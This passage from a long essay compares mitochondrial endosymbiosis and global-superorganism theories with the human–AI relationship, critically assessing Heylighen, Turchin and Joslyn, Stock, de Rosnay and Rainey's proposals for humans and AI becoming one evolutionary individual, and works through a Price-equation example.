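Natural selection still acts on mitochondria separately from the cells they live in. A cell contains many mitochondria, each with its own DNA, and a variant that is copied more often can spread even if it is worse at producing energy. Biologists call a variant selfish if it spreads with no benefit to the organism or at some cost to it. *Dissecting the sequential evolution of a selfish mitochondrial genome in Caenorhabditis elegans* (2024) studies one such variant in a small worm.

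Inheritance from one parent seems to limit this competition. In most animals the father's mitochondria break down while sperm are forming or after fertilisation, so the offspring gets only its mother's. These are nearly identical, so selection has little variation to act on. *Selfish genetic elements* (2018) calls this explanation widely held but notes that some biologists have challenged it. The rule also has exceptions. More than a hundred species of bivalves, the group that includes mussels, have separate male and female lines of mitochondria, according to *Mitochondrion-to-nucleus communication mediated by RNA export* (2024). *High-frequency biparental inheritance of plant mitochondria upon chilling stress* (2026) reports that in plants, cold and the loss of an enzyme that breaks down DNA can cause offspring to inherit the father's mitochondria quite often.

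This solution creates a new conflict, because mitochondria in males are not passed on. Most flowering plants produce both pollen and seeds, but they usually pass on their mitochondria only through seeds. A mitochondrial variant can therefore spread if it stops a plant from making pollen and so leaves more resources for seeds. Nuclear genes are passed on through pollen as well, so selection favours "restorer" genes in the nucleus that undo the effect. *Paternal Inheritance of Mitochondrial DNA May Lead to Dioecy in Conifers* (2024) explains this conflict, which has arisen many times. Beet alone has at least three types of mitochondria that cause male sterility, according to *Mitochondrial phylogeny and distribution of cytoplasmic male sterility-associated genes in Beta vulgaris* (2024).

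Similarly, in animals, a mitochondrial mutation that harms only males can persist because selection on mitochondria works through females. *Toward the Development of the Trojan Female Technique in Pest Insects* (2024) explores controlling pests by spreading mitochondria that make males less fertile.

Even after two billion years, the evolutionary interests of mitochondria and their hosts do not fully coincide. Conflict is limited partly because the host holds nearly all the genes and its reproduction determines which mitochondria reach the next generation. Applied literally to people, this would mean a larger system that decided who had children, which few people would want.

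### Three versions of the comparison

Writers who compare the human–machine relationship with this merger give people different roles. In Margulis and Sagan's forecast, people come close to being organelles of a machine system. For Levinson, AI is the organelle and the person is the cell. De Rosnay's planetary macro-organism is more like a society in which people and machines are both cells. The table compares these three views with the mitochondrion. Its last three columns describe the situation today, not what advocates expect.

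| | Mitochondrion in a cell | People as organelles in a machine system | AI as an organelle in people | People and AI as cells of a society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the host? | The cell | The network of machines that supplies food, power and communications | The person, though the AI runs in a data centre | No single partner; the society surrounds them all |
| Who reproduces? | The cell, with its mitochondria inside | People have children; people and factories make machines | People have children, who are born without AI; companies copy the AI | People and machines, separately |
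| Who keeps the instructions? | The nucleus, for about 99 per cent of the proteins | People keep their genes; more and more know-how is in software | The company that runs the AI | Nobody has them all; they are in genes, laws, books and code |
| Who can leave? | The host, very rarely; the mitochondrion, never | Some individuals; hardly a whole society | The person, at some cost; the company can also withdraw the AI | Individuals can change societies but can hardly live without one |

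The first version has one good parallel with gene loss. A shopkeeper whose chain works out all the orders has less need to know how to do it, and an unneeded skill can fade for much the same reason as an unneeded gene. But people can relearn a skill from a book or a colleague, while a mitochondrion has no similar way to recover its lost genes. People also still pass on their entire genome by themselves, which no organelle does.

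Levinson's version is the most reassuring because it leaves the person in charge. It has the opposite problem from the first, because the supposed organelle keeps its own instructions and the host has none of them. One AI system may also serve millions of people, and the company that runs it can change it overnight, while a mitochondrion belongs to one cell and has no outside owner. A closer biological comparison might be a future crop plant with an engineered organelle that supplies its nitrogen. According to Berkeley Lab (2024), Coale thinks the nitroplast could provide clues to building such an organelle. A seed company might then decide which plants had it and on what terms.

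The society version avoids having to say which partner contains the other, but it is the furthest from biology. In a major evolutionary transition, units that once reproduced separately become parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry included the origin of human societies with language in their 1995 list of these transitions. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) recounts critics' objection that people had not become parts of a higher-level individual as bacteria did. Adding AI to a human society does not answer this objection unless the combination also begins to reproduce as a whole, the possibility Rainey and Hochberg consider.

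None of the three versions matches the mitochondrion on reproduction. People may come to depend on machines as heavily as *Buchnera* depends on aphids, but so far people have not handed control of their reproduction to machines, and neither partner carries the other's instructions into the next generation.

### Whether lasting mergers are good for their parts

A merger can last two billion years because one partner has become unable to leave, not only because it is good for both. A mitochondrion with 13 protein genes stays in its cell whether or not its ancestors would have done better outside. Levinson treats biology as "a story of successful partnerships" that can guide us in designing AI, which encourages readers to assume that a lasting merger benefits both sides.

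We also see only the mergers that survived. Mills and colleagues draw on the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij, who argued that an innovation can look unique because the other groups that evolved it died out. He examined groups of organisms that had acquired the same innovation fairly recently, such as the shell tooth that some marine snails use to hunt. Between half and three-quarters of those with a fossil record had five species or fewer, and groups this small can easily disappear without trace.

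*Paulinella* fits the pattern. It acquired its photosynthetic bodies 90–140 million years ago and has three known species, whereas the much older merger that produced chloroplasts has led to over 500,000 species of land plants alone. Mills and colleagues write that if *Paulinella* had lived and died out more than 540 million years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not recognise its fossils as evidence of a separate merger. Vermeij suggested that bacteria and archaea may likewise have paired several times early on, and that only the pairing that led to us has living descendants.

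Mills and colleagues use this argument to suggest that such mergers may be more likely to occur than they seem. But the mergers' success rate remains unknown, because the lost ones might outnumber the survivors by a thousand to one or be very few. Someone who predicts that a merger between people and machines will go well because the mitochondrial one did is relying on a single famous success.

Many living partnerships never get that far. *Transient molecular chimerism for exploiting xenogeneic organelles* (2026) reports that *Rapaza viridis*, a single-celled predator, swallows green algae, expels their nuclei and keeps the chloroplasts, which work well for about two weeks and then decline. Karnkowska and colleagues describe single-celled *Euplotes* that frequently swap one set of endosymbionts for another, and many bacteria that live inside cells with little or no apparent benefit to the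 host. These cases fit poorly into a story about partnership, but there is no obvious reason why people and machines should resemble the mitochondrion more than they resemble *Rapaza* and its algae.

Advocates can reply that, whatever the odds were, the bacteria that did become organelles have been very successful by the usual biological measure, the number of descendants. A typical human cell contains hundreds or thousands of mitochondria, and nearly all animals and plants have them.

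This is true of the lineage, but the individual parts do not necessarily do well. Every mitochondrion in a man's body normally dies without descendants. More than 20 billion domestic chickens are alive at any time, but few people would take this as evidence that a battery hen has a good life. It is also unclear how much of the original bacterium has flourished, because most of a mitochondrion's proteins have no clear link to it.

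The chicken comparison works because a hen can suffer, and as far as anyone knows a bacterium can't. Even if bacteria have cognition in Hayles's sense, they have no plans that a host could ruin. So the bacterium lost almost all its biological autonomy but no personal autonomy, because it had none. People have aims and can object to an arrangement, and the history of mitochondria contains no evidence, for critics or advocates, about what would happen to that ability in a merger. Calling what happened to the bacterium "enslavement" credits it with a will of its own, and so does calling it a negotiated partnership.

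## Humanity and its machines as one global superorganism

People have compared society with a living body since at least Aristotle, and the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer built much of his sociology on it. Later sociologists mostly dropped the comparison, partly because it seemed to make people into cells that exist to serve the body. In the 1990s several writers revived the idea and added machines. Heylighen (2007), in *The Global Superorganism*, attributes the revival mainly to the growth of communication networks, which looked a lot like nerves.

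In *The Cybernetic Manifesto*, the computer scientist and Soviet dissident Valentin Turchin and the systems scientist Cliff Joslyn expected some people to merge into "super-beings". The American biophysicist Gregory Stock called humanity and its technology "Metaman" in a 1993 book. The French molecular biologist Joël de Rosnay called much the same thing the "cybiont" in *L'homme symbiotique* (1995), published in English as *The Symbiotic Man* (2000). Francis Heylighen, a cybernetician in Brussels, writes of a global superorganism whose nervous system, the "global brain", is growing out of the internet.

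These writers did not all reach the idea independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence for it than it would be if they had. Turchin, Joslyn and Heylighen worked together on the Principia Cybernetica Project, which published the Manifesto online, and de Rosnay was an associate of the project, according to Principia Cybernetica's *"The Macroscope", a book on the systems approach*. Heylighen also draws on Stock.

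### Cells, nerves and waste

| | Turchin and Joslyn | Stock | de Rosnay | Heylighen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | People | People; machines are more like shells and teeth | People | People |
| Nerves and memory | Language, which connects people and preserves what earlier generations learned | Sensors, telecommunications and computers, with humanity's accumulated knowledge as the memory | Computer and communication networks | Media and the internet, with libraries, schools and databases as the memory |
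| Metabolism | Not described, though culture is the "physiology" | The supply of food, water and energy | The economy's use of resources and disposal of waste | Mines, refineries, transport, factories and sewers |
| What drives integration | Evolution towards higher levels of control, and the wish for immortality | Technology and growing interdependence | New computers, networks and interfaces | Pressure on every part to become more efficient |
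| Can a person stay out? | Yes, out of the super-beings, and most people probably will | Hardly, since Metaman is spreading to all of humankind | No, since the cybiont includes all humans | Yes, but few will want to |

Heylighen works out the comparison in most detail, following matter as it moves through society. Mines and oil wells take it in, refineries digest it, transport circulates it, warehouses store it as the body stores fat, and sewers and chimneys remove the waste. The comparison fits well, but anything that processes materials for long enough needs most of these functions, so finding them in society does not show that society is an organism. A cruise ship, for example, also takes on fuel and food, distributes and stores them, and discharges waste.

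Heylighen partly accepts this. He says the issue is less whether society is a superorganism in the strict sense than whether it is useful to model it as one. But in a passage that organism.earth quotes, he makes the stronger claim that interdependence has already made the world's people into a single superorganism. In another paper, he presents the global brain as a metaphor for a positive but realistic future. The model, the factual claim and the hopeful metaphor need different kinds of support, and evidence that the model is useful would not show that humanity is already a superorganism.

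De Rosnay's cybiont is unusual in being ill. According to C·A·P's *Homo symbioticus*, a review of his book, global warming is the cybiont's fever, pollution and rubbish are diseases of its digestive system, and the hole in the ozone layer is its skin cancer. He blames an economy in which everyone pursues their own interests and together they produce a result nobody wants. This plausibly explains pollution, but it also weakens the comparison with an organism, because the cells of a healthy body do not usually ruin it by each doing what is best for itself, as cancer cells do.

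Another difficulty is that global society has no offspring. Heylighen replies that life requires autopoiesis, the continual self-production that Margulis and Sagan also relied on, but not reproduction. He points out that a childless aunt is still alive. People and machines together produce more people and machines, and only the world as a whole is closed enough to do this, since every country imports things it needs. But the aunt has a working liver because her ancestors reproduced and those with bad livers left fewer descendants. Global society has no such line of ancestors, so it has not undergone comparable selection for good health.

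Heylighen argues that a network can become more efficient without this kind of selection between networks, because its parts adapt to one another. A person who specialises in one task gets better at it, attracts more work and then needs other people to supply everything else. Firms and workers are also under pressure to produce more from less, because customers can switch to a rival. This reasonably explains why economies integrate. It explains less about why the result should be good for the whole, because a firm that saves money by polluting a river is also adapting to its customers.

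### A new level of control

In his 1977 book *The Phenomenon of Science*, Turchin proposed a test for when parts have become a larger whole. Formerly separate systems must join together, and a new level of control must emerge over them. He called this change a "metasystem transition" (Heylighen and Joslyn, 1995, *Towards a Theory of Meta-System Transitions*).

*Selection of Organization at the Social Level* (Heylighen and Campbell, 1995) uses an example from the biologist Leo Buss, the origin of animal bodies, to show how separate units can become one organism. Single cells at first feed and divide on their own, then some stay together after dividing and form a clump of similar cells. Each cell line can still gain by dividing faster than its neighbours, so a clump with specialised workers would tend to fill up with cells that divided and did no work. Having the same genes helps prevent this,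 but the clump also needs signals between neighbours that encourage a cell to divide in one place and stop it in another. A few cells become germ cells, which produce the next generation, while the rest specialise. Selection can then act on whole bodies, because a body whose cells divide out of turn leaves fewer offspring. The signals are part of the new level of control, although no single cell is in charge.

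The later steps seem much harder than the first. Of 23 groups of single-celled organisms that Buss counted, 17 have multicellular members. Only plants, fungi and animals have developed specialised cells in more than a handful of species. If societies are anything like cells, we should expect many to become well connected but very few to become organisms.

The world economy is connected, and Heylighen argues that the market also controls it. If the supply of wheat falls, the price rises, farmers respond by growing more, and the price comes down again. This feedback loop works like a thermostat's, with price in place of temperature, except that nobody sets the target. Heylighen takes his account of control from William Powers, who denied that control systems exist above the level of the individual. Powers thought a control system needs a goal, a sensor, a way to compare what it senses with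 the goal, and a means of acting, and that a society has no goals or perceptions of its own. Heylighen and Campbell took a middle position. They thought it debatable whether a market controls traders, but clear that it constrains them, since a trader whose prices stray too far from everyone else's goes broke.

Powers seems to have the better argument. A thermostat set to 20 degrees keeps that target however cold the room becomes. The market's target is demand, which depends on what people are able and willing to pay, so the target changes with the price it is supposed to regulate. After a failed harvest, hungry people without money add nothing to demand, so the market can balance while they starve. Heylighen does say that markets need governments to correct them, but the world market has no world government. He expected bodies such as the World Trade Organization to grow in importance, but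 the WTO's appeals body stopped working in 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

In The Technium's *The Ninth Transition of Evolution*, technology writer Kevin Kelly gives four signs of a transition to a planetary organism of people and machines: more cooperation, wider interdependence, more complex flows of information and a new level of control. The internet plainly shows wider interdependence and more complex flows of information, and Wikipedia is a fair example of more cooperation. The new level of control would be something comparable to DNA or a government, which takes control of some functions for the benefit of the members.

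Heylighen thought in 2007 that the web was close to learning as a brain does. He and his colleague Johan Bollen designed a system that strengthened the link between two pages whenever people read one soon after the other, much as connections between neurons strengthen with use. Given the words "building", "work" and "paper", their prototype produced "office". Search engines and recommendation systems now learn from their users on a vast scale, so he was right that the web would learn. But rival companies own these systems and steer them towards their own aims, chiefly revenue. Each company largely controls its own service, but none controls the whole internet.

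Several sympathetic writers also find the control lacking. Principia Cybernetica's bibliography, *References on the Global Brain / Superorganism*, summarises Heylighen and Campbell as concluding that humanity did not yet count as a superorganism. *Information-energy metasystem model*, a later paper in the same tradition, says that a global superorganism is developing but that present human control systems look inadequate for giving it a stable goal. Battaglia, Mei and Dumas (2018), in *Systems of Global Governance in the Era of Human-Machine Convergence*, compare societies with nervous systems, hoping to design better institutions, and suggest that institutions may always lag behind the behaviour and technology they are meant to govern. The world economy and the internet therefore seem to meet half of Turchin's definition, and Rainey and Hochberg's conditions for an evolutionary individual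 are stricter still.

### Whether integration makes people freer

Many people associate the idea of a superorganism with totalitarianism, which Turchin had lived under. He and Joslyn describe the conflict between integration and freedom as the basic contradiction in humanity's development, but they think people can resolve it. Heylighen goes further and argues that integration generally increases freedom.

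His simplest example is the traffic code. Driving on the right rather than the left is an arbitrary rule that everybody has to follow, but without one nobody could drive far or fast, so drivers give up a small freedom to gain a much larger one. He makes a similar point about society in general. A hermit is free of other people's rules but spends most of the day finding food and shelter, while someone in a rich country can choose among thousands of occupations and fly to another continent. Stock adds, in extracts on organism.earth, that Metaman offers an average person in the developed world what royalty would once have envied.

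Heylighen also thinks that a superorganism would benefit from leaving people alone. He relies on Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from cybernetics under which, roughly, a controller needs at least as much variety in its responses as the system it controls has. A central authority cannot match the variety of a whole society, so it does better to delegate. A hospital's managers, for example, need to check that the rooms are clean but can leave the method to the cleaners or an outside firm. Soviet planners ignored this principle and could not work out how many shoes the population needed. An ant colony also finds food more efficiently if some ants regularly leave the trail.

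This is a good argument against Soviet planning, but the freedom it supports is rather narrow. The cleaners choose how to clean, while the hospital decides which rooms need cleaning and how clean they must be. A system can delegate a great deal without giving anyone personal autonomy. The argument also depends on how difficult supervision is. Ashby's law is a reason to delegate when the people at the top cannot follow what everyone is doing, but computers make this easier. For example, a warehouse manager who uses scanners to time every item a worker picks has less need to trust the worker's judgement.

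Heylighen's own comparison supports the objection that a superorganism disciplines its cells. He gives society an immune system, made up mainly of the police, the courts and the army, which deals with invaders and with "internal renegades" such as criminals and terrorists. He compares these renegades with cancer cells that have stoped obeying the body's laws. Every society restrains violent people, so this is not sinister in itself. But immune systems sometimes attack healthy tissue, and a suspected cell has no way to argue that it is harmless. People have courts, appeals and newspapers so that they can contest such treatment.

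Turchin and Joslyn's biological example has a similar problem. They argue that cells keep metabolising and dividing after they unite into a body, and that people in a super-being could likewise keep exercising free will, which they call the human being's "biological function". But the body strictly controls cell division, and most nerve cells in an adult never divide again. If free will survived in a super-being only as far as division survives in a body, most people could exercise it only when that suited the super-being.

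Heylighen's better reply is that cells usually specialise early and permanently, while people can change jobs. He could add that people can also change countries and governments. These abilities are a large part of why people in modern societies are free. But Heylighen presents the ability to change jobs as an important remaining difference between a society and an organism, so it supports the claim that people can be free in an integrated society, but not that they would be free in something more like an organism.

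Heylighen thinks society could in principle tolerate those who stay out of the superorganism, such as hermits, communes and isolated monasteries, provided they do not endanger anyone inside. He expects few people to want this life, and says that the remaining rainforest tribes have escaped integration largely because global society preserves their niche. Countries would find staying out harder, since they would lose trade and new technology and fall behind, as Albania and North Korea did. He also calls global integration "inescapable", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it is optional.

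The Manifesto offers a clearer choice but leaves those who decline in a worse position. Turchin and Joslyn foresee integration in "width", meaning a world society and government, and in "depth", meaning super-beings whose members connect their nervous systems directly, far beyond what present neural implants do. They say that this second kind "can only be free" and that probably only a small part of humanity will join. They say the rest will live on as "human plankton", unable to compete with the integrated part, which will eventually control the universe. The first people offered a place could refuse and go on much as before, but later ones would be refusing in a world that super-beings already ran. The Manifesto does not say what the plankton could do if the super-beings treated them badly.

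### People are not ants

The workers in an ant colony are usually the queen's daughters and rarely breed, so a gene that made a worker selfish would have little chance to spread through her. Most people in a city are not close relatives, and nearly any of them may have children, so they compete with the people they work with.

Heylighen and Campbell do not dispute this. Donald Campbell, a psychologist who had long studied the evolution of social behaviour, saw competition among cooperators as the main obstacle to any human superorganism. Principia Cybernetica's *Human society* (1995), which cites their paper, says this competition has made people "profoundly ambivalent" social animals. Heylighen and Campbell compare it to competition among trees in a forest. Each tree has to grow taller or lose its light to the others, so they all grow taller, gather no more light on average and blow over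 more easily.

Their answer is that culture can do some of what shared genes do for ants. People tend to adopt the beliefs of the majority around them, so members of a small group come to hold much the same rules, and anyone who breaks them has a hard time. Different groups settle on different rules. Groups whose rules encourage cooperation do better and replace or absorb the others, so cooperation can spread among people who are not related.

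But this process needs more than one group, and Heylighen and Campbell say it tends to produce hostility towards outsiders as well as loyalty within the group. A global superorganism would have no rivals to compete with and no outsiders to unite its members against. Heylighen's later paper relies instead on trade, fast communication and values that he thinks all cultures share. These may be enough for a peaceful world, but they are much looser than the ties that hold an ant colony together.

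Heylighen also suggested in 2007 that human society is closer to a sponge or a slime mould, whose cells can live alone as well as together. This comparison fits people better than the ant colony does, but it is not entirely comforting. When cells of the slime mould *Dictyostelium* gather to reproduce, roughly a fifth die to form a stalk that lifts the others' spores off the ground.

Lack of kinship matters less between people and machines. Heylighen and Campbell point out that a lichen is a partnership between a fungus and an unrelated alga, each of which supplies something the other cannot make. Partners that differ compete for fewer resources, so they may cooperate more easily than similar ones. On this reasoning, people might form a closer union with machines than with one another, as long as the machines kept doing different work. A machine that does the same job as a person is more likely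 to compete with them.

### Wars, predictions and true believers

Kenneth Haygood, reviewing *Metaman*, complained that Stock gathered facts to support each point but did not examine the forces that might work against his superorganism. Another reviewer, Patric Hedlund, pointed to one such force, the war in Yugoslavia, which was falling apart as the book came out. She doubted that Metaman's growing self-awareness would be enough to stop it from destroying itself.

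Stock's earlier answer, as Heylighen reports it, was that regions such as Central Africa still suffered wars and famines because the superorganism's nerves and blood vessels had not yet properly reached them. This may explain some famines, since food cannot reach people where there are no roads, but it does not explain the wars in Yugoslavia, which had motorways, telephones and television. Sarajevo had hosted the Winter Olympics eight years before the siege began. In Rwanda in 1994, a radio station spread hatred and helped to organise the killing.

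Heylighen pays more attention to opposing forces. He warns that when goods, money and messages move with less resistance, so do diseases, computer viruses and financial panics. He compares this with the evolution of blood circulation, which let microbes travel through the body until white blood cells evolved to catch them. Even so, in March 2007, months before the worst financial crisis since the 1930s began, he suggested that global networks might explain the economy's "surprisingly stable growth".

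He expected most of the developments he described within 10 to 20 years, or by 2027 at the latest, and wrote that if several of his predictions proved false, that would be enough reason to abandon the model. The results so far are mixed. Software that learns from its users is widespread, and he was right that people would carry a network connection wherever they went. He also expected automated tunnels to deliver goods to people's basements, and said that the Netherlands was already testing prototypes, but deliveries there still depend on lorries and vans. His forecast that governments and corporations would lose power to control society looks doubtful, given how few companies run the networks he had in mind.

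In *One Half a Manifesto*, published by Edge in 2000, the computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier attacked a broader outlook that he called "cybernetic totalism". He described it as a set of interlocking beliefs that could change human experience more than any earlier ideology or religion. One of these beliefs is that people are nothing more than patterns of information. He thought some of the outlook's power came from its intellectual appeal, but most came from the technology its believers were building.

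None of the five writers seems to have answered Lanier directly. Heylighen's superorganism requires only trade, machines and communication, so it could exist whatever people ultimately are. Lanier's point about believers still applies, because engineers who think integration is inescapable have less reason to ask whether they should be building it.

Lanier's view that a person is more than a pattern is a bigger problem for Turchin and Joslyn. They hold that a human being is "a certain form of organization of matter", which might survive even a complete change of material, and the main reward they offer for joining a super-being is immortality. If Lanier is right, someone who joined might die and leave behind a very good copy. Turchin and Joslyn insist that a super-being must preserve each member's creative free will. But *Super- and/or Meta-being(s)*, a Principia Cybernetica page they wrote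 with Heylighen in 1993, leaves open whether the result would be a society of beings or a single one.

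## Rainey and Hochberg: humans and AI as one evolutionary individual

Heylighen did not require his global superorganism to reproduce. Paul Rainey, who studies bacterial evolution at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, does require reproduction, because natural selection cannot shape something that leaves no descendants. In three papers he has asked whether people and AI could come to reproduce and evolve as a unit.

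In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) argues that a simple law could turn people and their personal AI devices into one evolutionary individual, and calls this "imminently realizable". In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, an opinion piece in PNAS, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) consider an AI spread through institutions worldwide. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) describes three routes to a merger and concludes that a worldwide AI would not complete one by itself. His claims have become more cautious over the three papers, although AI has become much more capable.

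### What an evolutionary individual is

Natural selection needs units that differ, leave offspring and pass on their differences. If the differences also affect how many offspring each unit leaves, the units are evolutionary individuals. A bee is one. So is a whole honeybee colony, because colonies differ from each other and found new colonies, which take after the parent colony because they come from the same queen's line. For a person and an AI to be one individual together, the pair would have to meet the same conditions:

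1. *Variation.* Pairs differ in ways that affect how many new pairs they leave.
2. *Reproduction.* The pair gives rise to new pairs. It isn't enough for the person to have children.
3. *Inheritance.* New pairs resemble the pair they came from, including in how the person and the AI work together.

A major evolutionary transition in individuality happens when units that used to reproduce separately become parts of a larger unit that meets these conditions. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's list of major transitions is broader because it also includes changes in how living things store and pass on information, such as the origin of language. AI could be a major transition in this broader sense, as writing arguably was, without people and AI becoming one individual. *Evolving AI*, ProSocial World's page for an October 2026 meeting at Harvard, starts from the premise that AI can be seen as a major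 transition, but it counts either a new system of inheritance or a new level of individuality as one. According to the abstract of a talk at KLI, an Austrian research institute, vague definitions have led researchers to opposite conclusions about our own species. Some think that genetic mixing has stalled a human transition, and others that institutions have already completed it.

Biologists also classify transitions by whether the partners are related. In a "fraternal" transition, relatives stay together, as when dividing cells form a body. In an "egalitarian" one, unrelated partners unite, as the two microbes did that became the complex cell, though they don't necessarily end up equal. Since the mid-1990s, some scientists have suggested that human society is going through an evolutionary transition, as *Human societal development* recounts. Rainey thinks a fraternal transition in people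 is very unlikely, because societies do not leave daughter societies that resemble them. One society may replace another, but he considers this an ecological process rather than reproduction, like grey squirrels replacing red ones in Britain.

A government could in theory force such a transition by assigning everyone to a group, forbidding marriage and migration between groups, and splitting any group that did well into two. Rainey thinks this would always need harsh enforcement, because individuals would keep gaining by breaking the rules. Groups might hold together without enforcement if one family did all the breeding and everyone else worked for it, as in a beehive, but he considers this almost infinitely unlikely and says it would be "truly horrific" to people alive today. He thinks an egalitarian transition with AI is far more likely.

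### Reeds, bacteria and telephones

Selection among groups can't explain how groups first began to reproduce, because it requires groups that already do. This makes the start of any transition awkward to explain, since reproduction is complicated and biologists usually explain complicated traits by natural selection.

Rainey answers that something outside the group can do the reproducing at first. He imagines a pond where bacteria need oxygen from the surface and can stay there only by clinging to reeds. A single cell settles on each reed and grows into a mat, which sinks when it gets too heavy. A cell from another mat then drifts over and starts a new one on the empty reed. The new mat resembles the one its founder came from, so mats vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, although no cell has evolved any ability to make this happen. Mats that last longer leave more descendants, and over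 time the cells may evolve their own way of founding new mats and stop needing the reeds. Rainey calls this "ecological scaffolding".

He also reports an experiment with two partners, strains of a bacterium that differed only in that one glowed red and the other green. His colleagues filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of each strain, so an even mixture looked yellow. Every 48 hours they kept 30 wells, discarded the rest, and started two new wells from each one they had kept, using samples of about 100 cells. When they chose the wells at random, the green strain, which grew slightly faster, had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they kept the yellowest wells, both strains survived.

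Selection among groups can therefore preserve a partnership that competition inside each group would destroy. But the experimenters imposed the selection, and the bacteria did not have to evolve any way of staying together. Rainey relies on mathematical models for that step. In these models, partners evolve interactions that keep the mixture steady even after the outside selection stops.

For people, the scaffold would be a law requiring everyone to own an AI device and, when they had a child, to have its contents copied to a new device for the child. Rainey thinks this rule is enough. The device would depend on its owner from the start, and he expects selection on the human-device pairs to make owners depend on their devices too. He notes that many parents already hand down old phones with their apps and information still on them. Copying only one parent's device would probably work best,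 judging by mitochondria, which are normally inherited from one parent.

Parents can also hand down hammers, and Rainey considers whether this makes AI less special. He accepts that people and hammers have shaped each other in a similar way, but says that a hammer hardly learns, whereas AI can respond to its owner at once, so dependence could develop much faster. That seems right, but it is a difference of speed. If a family of blacksmiths always passed its hammers to its children, and their quality affected how many children survived, the family and its hammers would also come close to meeting the conditions. So a composite could count as an evolutionary individual in a minimal sense long before it resembled an organism.

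Rainey's word "imminently" also describes the law better than its effects. The bacteria completed their 35 rounds in 70 days, but 35 human generations would take about nine centuries. A parliament could pass the law next year, but no one could tell for a very long time whether families and their devices had evolved together.

### Three routes to a merger

In their PNAS piece, Rainey and Hochberg imagine an AI that is "diffuse in structure, nonreplicating, yet unified in function" and that comes to advise and mediate throughout society. Bownds reproduces the passage in his blog post *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025). He takes them to suggest that today's competition between cultures could turn into faster competition between combinations of cultures and AI. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*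 (2025), people would supply reproduction and energy, and the AI would be the centre for information.

The institute's release lists early signs of such a future. AI already influences whom people choose as partners, which careers they follow and what education they can get. People train AI, which then shapes how people behave, and doing without it may become harder. But influence over who has children with whom doesn't by itself create a new organism, since village matchmakers had it too. The listed signs show influence and growing dependence, but they are weak evidence of whether humans and AI reproduce as a unit.

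AI also differs from the ancestor of the mitochondrion in that people made it rather than acquiring it from outside. In his 2026 paper, Rainey calls a transition "autogenic" when a lineage produces the component it later merges with. Most things a lineage produces never lead to such a transition. A duplicated gene remains part of the same organism, and languages and tools change how people live without becoming separate members of a new individual.

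Transmissible cancers show that something an organism produces can begin to evolve independently of it. In dogs, Tasmanian devils and several kinds of shellfish, tumour cells have spread from one animal to another as parasites and continued to evolve as separate lineages. Rainey also cites experiments in which microbes that first exploited their group later became its means of reproduction, starting new groups much as eggs and sperm start new bodies.

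These cases establish that a part can become a separate lineage and that such a lineage can be drawn back in. They are weaker evidence about AI, because all of them involve cells, which could already copy themselves. Rainey describes three ways in which AI might make up the difference:

1. *Persistent AI.* A system, or a network of systems, shapes people's lives and changes through retraining, but has no offspring.
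2. *Replicating AI.* AI systems copy themselves, vary and evolve as separate lineages, then form partnerships with people.
3. *Inherited AI.* Parents pass AI on to their children under a stable rule, as with the copied devices.

Persistent AI can change which people have more children without creating a new individual. If one system helped assign jobs and homes throughout a country, and people who worked easily with it had more children, selection would change the human population over many generations. But only the people would have descendants, because the AI would still be the same system, updated many times. Similarly, a genetic variant that lets adults digest milk became common where people kept dairy cattle, but this did not make a farmer and his dairy one organism.

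Rainey discusses a borderline case in which institutions allowed people to reproduce only in conjunction with particular AI systems. Their chances of having children would then depend on the AI, and he says this would be "edging toward" a transition. But he places persistent AI largely outside full Darwinian individuality unless the combination of human and AI itself reproduces. This matters for the PNAS argument because the non-replicating system that he and Hochberg imagined is a form of persistent AI, as are today's large language models in Rainey's view.

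With replicating AI, the two partners would start with separate interests, as many partners in nature do, and would need some way to punish or avoid cheats. Rainey considers inherited AI the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition, because the combination would have parents and offspring from the start. This inheritance wouldn't require putting AI into human eggs or sperm. He thinks the two routes could also lead to the same result, whether an outside partner is drawn into the family line or a family possession becomes part of it.

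### Selection between groups, in numbers

Suppose that groups which rely heavily on AI do better than other groups, but that people within each group drift away from it. Whether average reliance rises or falls depends on which effect is larger. The geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that separates them:

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E(WΔZ)

Here Z is a group's reliance on AI, from 0 to 1, and W is its success, meaning how many successors it leaves. The average success is w̄, and Δz̄ is the change in average reliance from one generation of groups to the next. Cov is covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and E is an average.

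In this invented example, two groups are the same size. One has a reliance of 0.8 and a success of 1.2, and the other has a reliance of 0.2 and a success of 0.8, so average reliance is 0.5 and average success is 1. Reliance falls by 0.05 from each group to its successors.

The covariance term measures selection between groups. The more reliant group is 0.3 above average in reliance and 0.2 above average in success, and the other group is below average by the same amounts. Multiplying the two differences gives +0.06 for each group, so the covariance, which is the average of these products, is +0.06.

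The remaining term, E(WΔZ), measures change inside the groups, giving more weight to groups that leave more successors. It is the average of 1.2 × −0.05 and 0.8 × −0.05, which is −0.05. The two terms add up to +0.01. Since average success is 1, average reliance rises from 0.50 to 0.51, even though it fell inside both groups. The yellow wells worked in roughly the same way, because the green bacteria spread within wells while selection between wells held them back.

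The equation doesn't show that reliance caused the success. Richer groups might do better anyway and also be able to afford more AI. The equation also doesn't show that the groups are evolutionary individuals, because it is an accounting method that holds for any set of ancestors and descendants, including restaurant chains.

It does help show why a rise in reliance may have little to do with selection. Suppose a company releases a better model and reliance rises by 0.10 in both groups, instead of falling by 0.05. Average reliance then rises from 0.50 to 0.66, with selection between the groups contributing 0.06 and the new model 0.10. If the less reliant group then copied the other's habits completely, the groups would no longer differ in reliance, and the covariance would be zero.

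Such copying is common. *From Firms to Computation* (2025), which extends this kind of theory to institutions, points out that institutions pass knowledge to other organisations as well as to their own successors. Much of AI's spread may therefore be more like people copying a fashion than like inheritance within a family.

### What the offspring would be

Applying the equation requires knowing which new groups descend from which old ones. This is hard to determine for groups of people and AI, and the difficulty differs between families, cultures and firms.

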